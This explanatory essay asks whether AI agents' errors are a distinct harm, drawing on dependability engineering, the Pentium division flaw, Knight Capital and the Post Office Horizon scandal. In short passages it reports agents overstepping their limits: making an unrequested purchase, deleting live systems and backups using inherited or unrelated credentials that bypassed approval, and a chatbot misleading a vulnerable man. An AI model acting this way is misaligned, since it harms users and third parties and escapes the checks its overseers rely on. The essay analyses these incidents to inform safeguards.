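# Are errors by AI agents a tolerable failure or a distinct kind of harm?

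## Tools that answer and agents that act: what the dispute is about

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, send messages or make payments, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Agents make mistakes, as all software does, and people disagree about what kind of problem those mistakes are. Some people see them as the familiar unreliability of software with more at stake. Others think a mistake that has already moved money or deleted data is a different kind of harm from a wrong answer and needs different safeguards.

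A small example illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose a company uses an AI system to read its suppliers' invoices. One invoice is for $2,500, but the system reads it as $12,500 because of a stray pen mark in front of the figure. If the system only shows the figure on a screen, a clerk can check it against the paper before paying. If the system can also make payments from the company's bank account, it sends the supplier $12,500. The misreading is the same in both cases, but in the second the company is already $10,000 short, and remains so until somebody notices and the supplier returns the money.

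### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the branch of computing that studies how systems fail, has separate words for the stages of such a mishap. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. The pen mark is a fault from outside the system, and the number 12,500 in the system's memory is an error. The failure occurs when that number leaves the system, as a figure on a display or as a payment. Many errors never cause a failure, because a check inside the system rejects the bad value or the program never uses it.

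In the same scheme, one system's failure is an external fault for any system that receives its service, and Avižienis and colleagues count people as systems for this purpose. So the wrong figure on the screen is a failure of the invoice reader and a fault for the clerk. The clerk may catch the error, or may believe it and make a wrong payment, which is the next failure in the chain. If the invoice reader has bank access, the clerk is no longer in between, and the failure goes straight to the bank, which receives a properly formed instruction and has no invoice to compare it with.

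Writing about AI mostly uses "error" more loosely, for the visible mistake, which an engineer would already call a failure. Two narrower terms matter more in the dispute. A wrong output is an incorrect answer, figure or text, while a wrong action is a change in the world that the person in charge did not want. Either can occur without the other. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged the journalist's card. The mistake was the purchase, whatever the agent had found out about prices, because the journalist had only asked a question.

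An answer-only tool is a system whose only effect is the output it shows, so it can cause harm only through someone who relies on that output. A pocket calculator is one, and so is a chatbot with no tools. Whether a system is answer-only depends on its set-up rather than the software inside, and this can easily change. The invoice reader stops being answer-only if the company gives it the bank credentials, or if the company, without adding any AI, connects its output to an old payment program that pays whatever figure it receives.

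### The worst-case argument

The case for treating agents' errors as special rests on an argument about worst cases:

1. An answer-only tool has no effect except the output it shows.
2. The worst that such a tool can do by itself is therefore to show a wrong output.
3. Any further harm requires someone to rely on that output, and whoever relies on it has a chance to check it first.
4. An agent's wrong action changes the world without that intermediate step.
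5. The worst case of an agent's error is therefore the worst action that its permissions allow.

Here, "permissions" means what a system is technically able to do with the accounts and credentials it can reach, regardless of what it has been told to do.

The claims about the tool itself follow from the definition. The argument depends more on a person having a chance to check the output, and in practice that chance may be worth little. Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents includes a A$440,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for an Australian government department, which contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model, and an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. In a much worse case, a chatbot persona assured a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an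 address at which to meet. He died while trying to travel there. Both cases fit the argument, because the harm happened through someone relying on a wrong output. But they also show that the argument doesn't limit how severe the harm from a wrong answer can be, only how it comes about.

Safety engineers faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sorts ordinary software into five levels according to how much control it has and whether anything can intervene. Level 1, "autonomous", is software that controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of safe detection and intervention. Level 4, "influential", is software that supplies information for an operator's decisions, where no accident follows if the operator does nothing. These two levels seem to match the distinction between acting and answering, but level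 2 includes both. It covers software that controls hazardous hardware directly but leaves time to intervene, as well as displays that require an operator to act at once, where a fault in the display would let an accident happen.

Where the possible harm is catastrophic, the standard requires engineers to analyse level 1 and level 2 software down to the code, but only the requirements and architecture of level 4 software. It requires safety testing in every case. The standard therefore generally supports the worst-case argument, with the correction that an answer people have no time to question deserves nearly as much suspicion as an action.

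### Errors as a rate

One view, which may be called the rate view, treats errors as a quantity that engineers can measure, price and reduce. It comes from risk analysis rather than from writing on AI. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) observe that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks, and that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. On this view, neither agents nor any alternative, including the clerk, can meet a demand that they never cause harm, so the sensible comparison is between the agent's losses and those of the process it replaces.

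The view extends to large losses. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US aviation regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a regulator can set an acceptable rate for air crashes, a bank can presumably set one for mistaken transfers. Avižienis and colleagues similarly define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. On this view, an agent that pays the wrong amount differs from a program that displays the wrong amount only in the size of the loss and how likely somebody is to prevent it.

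The view is hard to apply without a failure rate, and *MIL-STD-882E* does not use one for software. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, rules out historical data as a basis, and uses the software's degree of control instead of probability. Agents' failures are somewhat easier to count because a tester can run the same task hundreds of times, though this helps much less with rare errors than with common ones.

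### Errors that act as a distinct category

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give the clearest statement of the opposing position in *Designing for Doubt*. A chatbot's failure, they argue, is typically informational. The user notices the mistake and discards the output, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's failure is operational, because its effects outlast the conversation. They say explicitly that the two kinds of failure differ in more than severity and require different design responses.

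They give three reasons. First, many actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Second, uncertainty compounds. An agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step builds the later steps on it, and may end up working from a chain of guesses. Third, the decision to go ahead usually leaves no record of what the agent lacked and no point at which a person could have objected. They therefore propose a rule that would make little sense for a simple tool such as a calculator. Before a step whose preconditions are unmet, the agent should pause, name what is missing, and then ask, run one check or hand the task over.

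Kaffes argues in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that the threat is mistakes that happen quietly, quickly and at scale, not mistakes as such, which people make all the time. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that software has usually failed by freezing or crashing, while agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path that nobody wanted. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

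There is a further consideration, which seems to me-free of any of these: the injured person may never have relied on anything.

Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. That member had no dealings with the agent or its user. Unlike a wrong answer, a wrong action can hurt someone without first persuading anyone.

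The category view, however, understates how serious wrong outputs can be. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents by autonomy and by failure mode. Autonomy was "low" where the user took part in each contribution and "high" where the agent took the lead. A failure mode is a way in which a system can fail, regardless of how often it happens or how much harm it does. Four of their twelve modes concern what happens after something has gone wrong, and an incident can fall under several modes.

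| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later steps or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure is visible, but nobody can stop it in time | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Those affected cannot undo or remedy the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

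Unnoticed errors make up a larger share of the low-autonomy incidents, which is not what one would expect if users read the output and spot mistakes. The large difference between the two levels of autonomy is in the time to step in. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from such differences, because their collection holds only reported failures, and their low-autonomy group includes devices that act, such as an Alexa speaker that sent a couple's private conversation to an employee. All twelve failure modes appeared at both levels. The researchers conclude that greater autonomy more often changed the form of a failure than its underlying category, which does not establish that agents' errors are a separate kind of harm.

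### Permissions and reversibility

A third group holds the permissions view, which would draw the line at whether a system can take an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo at reasonable cost. This line doesn't depend on AI, since traditional software, whose behaviour follows from written code, also moves money and deletes files. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly asks what damage the available tools and permissions would allow, and then whether anyone could undo each damaging action. A deleted server is only a nuisance if a backup exists, but may otherwise be a permanent loss. Vanlightly's precedent for cascading damage is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses in 2012 involved no AI agent.

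Amazon took this position in defence of its own product. In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times quoted an anonymous source who said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied in February 2026 that a misconfigured role had caused the outage, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, AI or not, or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error, but said that in this case an AI agent had made it.

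Amazon has an obvious interest in blaming the settings, but the retort does not refute its account. Nobody denies that the agent acted; the question is what made the damage possible. Amazon responded by changing permissions, making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. But its account leaves out that permissions acceptable for one user may not be acceptable for another. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval. A company may give an engineer the power to delete a live system because it trusts the engineer not to use that power to fix a bug, but an agent with the same access has not earned that trust.

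### The expected loss, and what an average hides

A simple estimate puts the disagreement into numbers. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of an event by its damage, a calculation that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets out. With a term for checking, it becomes:

expected loss per task = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

The error rate is the share of tasks that go wrong. The catch rate is the share of errors that a person or a check stops before they do damage. Avižienis and colleagues call the corresponding quantity "coverage". Severity is how much damage a failure does.

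Suppose a system processes 10,000 invoices and misreads 1% of them, and each error that gets through loses the company $10,000. If a clerk checks the system's work and catches 90 of the 100 errors, 10 wrong payments go out and the company loses $100,000, or $10 per invoice. If no one checks, all 100 go out and the company loses $1 million, or $100 per invoice. The loss is ten times as large even though the system is equally accurate in both cases.

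On the rate view, the company could cut the error rate to 0.1% and match the clerk's result without a clerk, or it could keep the clerk as long as checking costs less than $90 per invoice. On the category view, the company needs to restore the catch rate, and automated checks may be able to do that. In a preliminary test over 144 scenarios, the checks that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian designed blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions. The permissions view concerns the size of each loss. If suppliers return enough of the money to bring the average loss per error down to $2,000, the unchecked system costs $20 per invoice instead of $100.

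The 90% catch rate is the least certain number here. Wang and colleagues review research that found that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. A clerk whose catch rate falls to 50% lets through $50 per invoice, even though the screen looks the same.

The other weakness is that multiplying the error rate by the size of the loss can make very different risks look equal. The unchecked invoice reader has an expected loss of $100 per task, and so does an agent that goes wrong once in 100,000 tasks and then loses $10 million. Over 10,000 tasks, the invoice reader costs about $1 million, spread over about a hundred errors that a company can budget for. The other agent has about a 90% chance of losing nothing, but in the remaining 10% or so of cases the company loses at least $10 million, which may put it out of business. A trial would give little warning,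 because a tester would need some 300,000 tasks without a single such loss to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as "probability and consequence", and objected to multiplying the two because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare catastrophe. Avižienis and colleagues go further and allow that the harm from a catastrophic failure may be "incommensurably" greater than the benefit of the service, in which case its severity cannot be given a number.

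A list of scenarios includes only those somebody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an entry, with its own probability, for everything the analyst had missed. For agents that entry may be large. The coding agent that deleted the company PocketOS's live database and its backups in about nine seconds used an access token meant for managing domains. Permissions help because they do not depend on a forecast. A daily limit of $50,000 on the agent's bank account rules out the $10 million transfer even if nobody has estimated its probability, provided that the bank enforces the limit and it is not just written in the agent's instructions.

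## Why a calculator is expected never to be wrong: the Pentium division flaw

In 1994 Intel's new Pentium processor turned out to divide certain numbers incorrectly. The errors were small, and so rare that most owners would never have encountered one. When it divided, the chip only returned a number, so by the worst-case argument it was one of the least dangerous kinds of tool. Owners still refused to accept the flaw, and it cost Intel $475 million. The likely damage was far too small to explain their reaction.

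### How the chip divided

Long division produces a quotient one digit at a time, and the hard part is choosing each digit. The Pentium used a fast method called SRT division, which tolerates a slightly wrong choice because later digits can be negative and correct it. For example, when dividing 87 by 3, one could guess 3 as the first digit instead of 2. Thirty threes make 90, which is 3 too much, so the next digit is −1. The answer is then 30 − 1, or 29.

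The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it did three things:

1. It took the leading bits of the remainder and of the divisor and looked up the next digit in a table with 2,048 cells.
2. It subtracted that digit times the divisor from the remainder.
3. It multiplied the result by 4 and began again.

Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that the method can correct only limited errors. Since no digit is greater than 2, the remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which is 8/3. If the remainder exceeds 8/3 of the divisor, no later digits can make up the difference. Suppose the remainder is just below that limit. The right digit is 2, and the next remainder is 4 × (8/3 − 2), or 8/3 of the divisor again, which is still within the limit. If the table returns 0 instead, the next remainder is about ten times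 the divisor, and later digits can't correct the error.

Five cells at the upper edge of the Pentium's division table held 0 when they should have held 2. Intel blamed a script that had dropped some entries while transferring the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the silicon under a microscope. It counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and attributes them to a mathematical mistake about where the edge of the table lay.

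Five of the 2,048 cells were bad, but the chip seldom reached them. Edelman proves that it could reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor began with one of five bit patterns followed by six ones. Such divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of those numbers multiplied by a power of two. These restrictions also made the flaw hard to find by testing. Pratt (2005) points out in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that engineers who believe a cell is unreachable will not write a test to reach it.

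### 4195835 ÷ 3145727

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, made the flaw public after finding it while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, describes running the sums by two methods and on several machines. In October 1994, results from a Pentium and an older 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. Nicely suspected the compiler and then the circuit board. He became certain that the chip was at fault only after he got the same error from a third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop.

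An engineer, Tim Coe, then found a worse case, which became the standard test:

- correct result: 4195835 ÷ 3145727 = 1.333820449…
- Pentium's result: 4195835 ÷ 3145727 = 1.333739068…

The divisor is 3 × 2²⁰ − 1, just below one of the dangerous values. The Pentium's quotient differs from the correct one by about 0.0000814, a relative error of 0.006%. Multiplying the Pentium's quotient by 3145727 gives 4195579, which is 256 less than the original dividend. On a $2,500 invoice, the same relative error would be 15 cents. This was close to the largest error the flaw could produce, and most of the wrong quotients were correct to eight or nine digits.

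### Once in 27,000 years or every 24 days

Intel and IBM published very different estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would meet the flaw.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely to turn up in a division. IBM Research (1994) objected that some patterns are more common in real calculations. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3, and dividing by such a number could trigger the flaw. When IBM added and subtracted random prices such as $4.57, about one result in 300 was a risky divisor. IBM took 1 in 1,000 as the typical rate, assumed that 1 in 100,000 numerators would produce an error with a risky divisor,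 and multiplied the two to get one error in 100 million divisions.

That accounts for a factor of about 90. The number of divisions accounts for a factor of 4,200, and IBM's case was weak here. IBM assumed 15 minutes a day of continuous recalculation at about 5,000 divisions a second. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade-journal article from that December, Gwennap replied that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and a division that came out right the first time will come out right again. Gwennap also noted that IBM sold a competing processor. Nicely, who did not sell processors, took a view closer to Intel's.

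Still, neither company could give a single error rate, because the rate depended on which numbers people were dividing, and Intel could not know that. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Gwennap estimated that someone doing heavy engineering work would encounter an error every three months to a year.

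### Intel's offer and its reversal

Intel had found the flaw in its own tests by the summer of 1994 and had begun correcting it in new chips without announcing it. After Nicely's discovery spread, Intel's president, Andrew Grove, apologised online in *My Perspective on Pentium* (Grove, 1994). He wrote that no microprocessor is ever perfect and that errors from the flaw "would be swamped by other known computer failure mechanisms", an argument that rests almost purely on the rate view. Intel offered to replace chips for people doing heavy scientific calculation, and its staff would decide who qualified by talking to each caller.

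On 12 December IBM suspended sales of its Pentium computers. Eight days later Intel (1994) announced that it would exchange the chip for any owner who asked. It conceded that its earlier policy had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some people, but maintained that most owners did not need a new processor. Intel's 1994 annual report put the charge at $475 million. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), this was a deliberately high estimate that included unsold faulty chips as well as replacements. Gwennap had expected the earlier, selective policy to cost less than $10 million.

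### Why owners would not accept it

One explanation is that division has a complete specification. IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic, requires the result of a basic operation to be accurate to the last bit, so the Pentium's quotient was wrong and Intel could not argue otherwise. Dividing the same two numbers also gave the same wrong answer every time, and anyone with a spreadsheet could see it. Ken Shoemaker, an engineer on the Pentium, thought this drove the outcry. But the specification cannot be the whole explanation, because Intel's 1995 list of Pentium defects included 20 others, and none of them caused a comparable outcry.

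Owners of the flawed chip also got nothing in exchange for the risk they ran, however slight it was. The older 486 divided correctly, though more slowly, and the Pentium's extra speed did not depend on the missing entries. *Intel's $475 million error* shows that the corrected table was smaller. Intel filled all the unused cells with 2, which simplified the pattern so much that the table needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112. Replacing millions of chips was expensive, but Intel paid for it.

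Gwennap was most worried that the error gave no warning. By the article's estimates, a Pentium would physically fail about once in 200 years and a typical Windows program probably every few days, but those failures usually crashed the machine. A crash loses work, but the user knows about it, whereas a wrong quotient can go unnoticed in a report for years. Yet people tolerated many silent errors in software. Nobody forced a recall of spreadsheets, even though Nicely estimated that a wrong result on a Pentium was between 1,000 and a million times more likely to come from the software than from the processor.

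The more convincing difference between the spreadsheet and the chip is that people check a spreadsheet with a calculator but don't check the calculator. In the expected-loss formula, the catch rate for a wrong division is therefore close to zero. Nicely caught one only by doing the same work twice on different machines, and he recommends doing this for any calculation that affects people's health or safety. When nobody checks, only a low error rate can keep the expected loss down. The manufacturer can't estimate the severity either, since the same division might set the colour of a pixel or the thickness of a beam.

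All of this is hard to separate from anger at how Intel behaved. The Los Angeles Times reported that users were furious that Intel had kept quiet, and angrier still when it proposed to decide who deserved a working chip. An earlier case suggests that Intel's behaviour mattered a good deal. Some of its 386 processors multiplied large numbers incorrectly at certain temperatures and voltages. Multiplication is as well specified as division, and people are no more likely to check it. But Intel labelled those chips as suitable only for 16-bit software, the fault was hard to reproduce, and the public soon forgot it. Another reason, according to Intel's annual report, is that by 1994 the PC had become a consumer product whose buyers expected more.

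### Rounding error

Calculators often give inexact answers. One third has no exact decimal or binary form, so a machine must round it, and a computer that is working correctly gives slightly less than 3 for 4.1 − 1.1. People accept this because the standard sets a limit on the error in advance. In the common double-precision format, a single operation can be off by at most about one part in 9 quadrillion (2⁻⁵³) over the normal range of numbers. The Pentium's error in Coe's example was about 550 billion times larger.

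The limit on rounding error also made the flaw detectable. Nicely knew how much rounding error to expect, and the discrepancy was orders of magnitude larger, so he could rule out rounding as the cause.

However, an error limit is not enough by itself. Edelman proved that the flawed Pentium had one too, since its quotient was never off by more than 0.00005 when both numbers were between 1 and 2. Many practical calculations need no more accuracy than that, but nobody had agreed to that limit when they bought the chip. Programmers can design around an error limit they know beforehand, but they can do much less about one that mathematicians work out after the chips are in use.

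### Arithmetic by language models

A language model working without tools predicts the digits of an answer as it predicts words, instead of computing them with a division circuit, and it is much less reliable than a calculator. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of random numbers from one to a hundred digits long. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most of the models were already making noticeable errors at 20 digits. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so these error rates may not apply to today's best models.

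Most of the mistakes came from misaligning the columns or carrying incorrectly. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In the carrying errors, the model carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. For some models, these carrying errors seemed to occur independently. If each column that adds up to 9 or 10 goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* such columns comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, a sum with 15 such columns would be right only 86% of the time.

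*An AI Odyssey, Part 1*, a blog post on the reliability of AI agents, contrasts the Pentium, whose errors engineers could define precisely, with AI models, whose errors are much harder to bound. Bie and colleagues' results only partly support this contrast, because the models' errors were often quite easy to describe. The errors were still hard to bound, since a misplaced column can make an answer wrong by a factor of eight and no standard limits how often that happens.

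Smaller errors may be harder to catch. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications to do without tools, and the models got between 25% and 61% of them right. When one of the models was wrong, it was off by 1.1% on average. That is about 180 times the Pentium's error in Coe's example, but on a $2,500 invoice it comes to $27.50, which a clerk could easily miss. The models were tiny by current standards, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial systems have improved and often use tools for larger calculations.

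For arithmetic, then, the calculator's standard transfers to language models without difficulty. A sum has one right answer whoever works it out, and a correct method costs almost nothing. For much of what else people ask of models, one or both of these conditions fail. A person's birthday has a single right answer, but no procedure can derive it from the name. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that training on text produces errors about such facts even if the text itself contains none. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, on a test where half the statements are true and half are random errors. Under their assumptions:

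rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

When facts follow no pattern, a model cannot tell whether an unfamiliar one is true, so it will state some false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it seldom learns to, because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for saying it doesn't know, so guessing can only raise its score. By contrast, people regard an error message as the correct response when they ask a calculator to divide by zero.

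Other tasks have no single right answer. A model can summarise a lease in many acceptable ways, and two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important, so nobody can require the whole summary to be exactly correct. People can still require the rent, the dates and the total due to be exact, which is a good reason to give those parts of the work to a tool that can be held to that standard instead of to the model.

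Bie and colleagues tested this for addition by letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its accuracy no longer collapsed as the numbers got longer. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied its answer. The addition was as dependable as any computer's, but the result still depended on the model calling the tool, giving it the right numbers and reporting its answer correctly. If the invoice reader misreads $2,500 as $12,500 and uses a calculator to add 20% tax, the calculator will correctly return $15,000, although the supplier is owed $3,000.

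## Financial software that acts on its errors: Knight Capital and the Post Office

Financial firms let software act on its own results long before AI agents existed. Two well-documented cases involving software without any AI suggest that acting on mistakes does not make agents' errors a new kind of harm. In 2012 a trading program at the US brokerage Knight Capital made billions of dollars' worth of share trades that nobody wanted. In Britain, the Post Office spent more than a decade prosecuting people who ran its branches for losses that existed only in its accounting system.

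### The server that Knight missed

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each to different exchanges and stop once it had bought all 1,000.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated what went wrong with this router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the failure back nine years:

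1. Until 2003 the router had a function called Power Peg, which a yes-or-no marker on an order, known as a flag, could switch on. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete to an earlier point in the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It reused the old flag to switch on the new code, and meant to delete Power Peg.
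4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and no second technician checked the work.

None of this did any damage until 1 August, when the exchange's programme began and orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending new orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

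In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own and had to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

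### Why it took 45 minutes to stop

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to any customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

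Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which was a reasonable first step when a system fails on the day of a new release. Without that code, flagged orders started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

In Wang and colleagues' collection of AI incidents, failures that people could see but not stop in time were far more common among highly autonomous systems than among those with little autonomy. Knight's failure was of this kind, although its router was ordinary code. The router also harmed people who had never relied on it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

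The rate view fits this case poorly. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so 212 mishandled orders would barely have changed its error rate. The permissions view fits much better, because the damage depended on how much the router could trade before something stopped it. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

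The controls the SEC found missing were fairly simple. A second technician could have noticed the missed server. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected the flood of orders, and an automatic limit could have stopped it. Both would have worked even if no one knew that Power Peg existed. Knight had tended to guard only against a repeat of its last error. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

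A supporter of the category view could reply that the category was always software that acts, and that AI agents are its newest members. The supporter could then keep the worst-case argument, which doesn't depend on AI, but would have to give up the claim that agents introduced the problem.

### Horizon's missing money

The Post Office case began with software that produced wrong figures. Most British post offices are small businesses whose owners, called postmasters or subpostmasters, run them under contract. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu that kept each branch's accounts. To check the accounts, a postmaster compares the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon calculates that the branch should hold. Suppose a customer pays in £500 and a bug records the payment twice. Horizon then shows £1,000, the postmaster counts £500,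 and the accounts show a loss of £500 although no money is missing.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that Horizon's bugs created illusory losses and gains, and that some Fujitsu employees knew this was possible before the first branches received the system. It also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. Postmasters began complaining almost at once, but for all practical purposes the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

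Horizon's false balances harmed people in two ways. First, the Post Office held postmasters liable under their contracts for apparent shortfalls, insisting in each case that the money was really missing. Some had to find tens or hundreds of pounds, while others went bankrupt. Second, postmasters and branch staff were prosecuted. In England and Wales, the Post Office itself brought prosecutions between 2000 and 2013. It used Horizon's figures as evidence of a loss and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain it. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland relied on the same data.

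About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and more than 700 were convicted, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Some went to prison. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

People took each of the steps that did this damage, including the prosecutions. In that respect the case fits the worst-case argument, but the chance to check Horizon's figures gave little protection. The Post Office relied on the balance and had little reason to question it, because the postmaster, not the Post Office, lost money from a false shortfall. The postmaster had a strong reason to check but no access to the evidence. Thomas Nicely could confirm the Pentium flaw by running the same division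 on other machines, but a postmaster had no second system to compare with Horizon.

The cash count might have served as that comparison. When the cash and the computer disagree, nobody can tell from the accounts alone which is wrong. The Post Office blamed the person who looked after the cash, so a check that could have exposed the bugs produced evidence against their victims.

### Why courts presumed that the computer was right

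A change in the law made it harder for postmasters to challenge the figures. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using computer records as evidence first had to show that the computer had been working properly and that there was no reason to think misuse had made the records inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this requirement, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

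According to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the lawyer Paul Marshall traces the change to the mistaken assumptions that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed in. These assumptions fit a frozen screen or a mistyped figure, but not a bug that produces a believable balance. If a postmaster sees no sign of an error and courts assume that operators cause most errors, an unexplained shortfall looks like the postmaster's doing.

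A defendant could in theory defeat the presumption with evidence of bugs. But the Post Office knew about bugs that a postmaster could not have seen and, according to the Solicitors Journal, did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. The Post Office had also argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it.

The presumption was not the only cause, and may not have been the main one. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, which announced a review of the rule in January 2025, blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It points out that no rule about computers can stop someone from misleading a court, and that trials could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

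This point has some merit. An organisation that insisted its data was always accurate would probably have told the courts so under the old rule too. But somebody would have had to support that claim with evidence and answer questions about it. Under the presumption, the Post Office could win without proving that Horizon was working properly.

### The 2019 judgment and redress

About 550 former postmasters sued the Post Office together. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon's bugs could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", the Law Gazette reported. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, he also wrote of the Post Office's "institutional obstinacy" in refusing to consider any other view of Horizon. By then postmasters had been complaining about false data for nearly twenty years.

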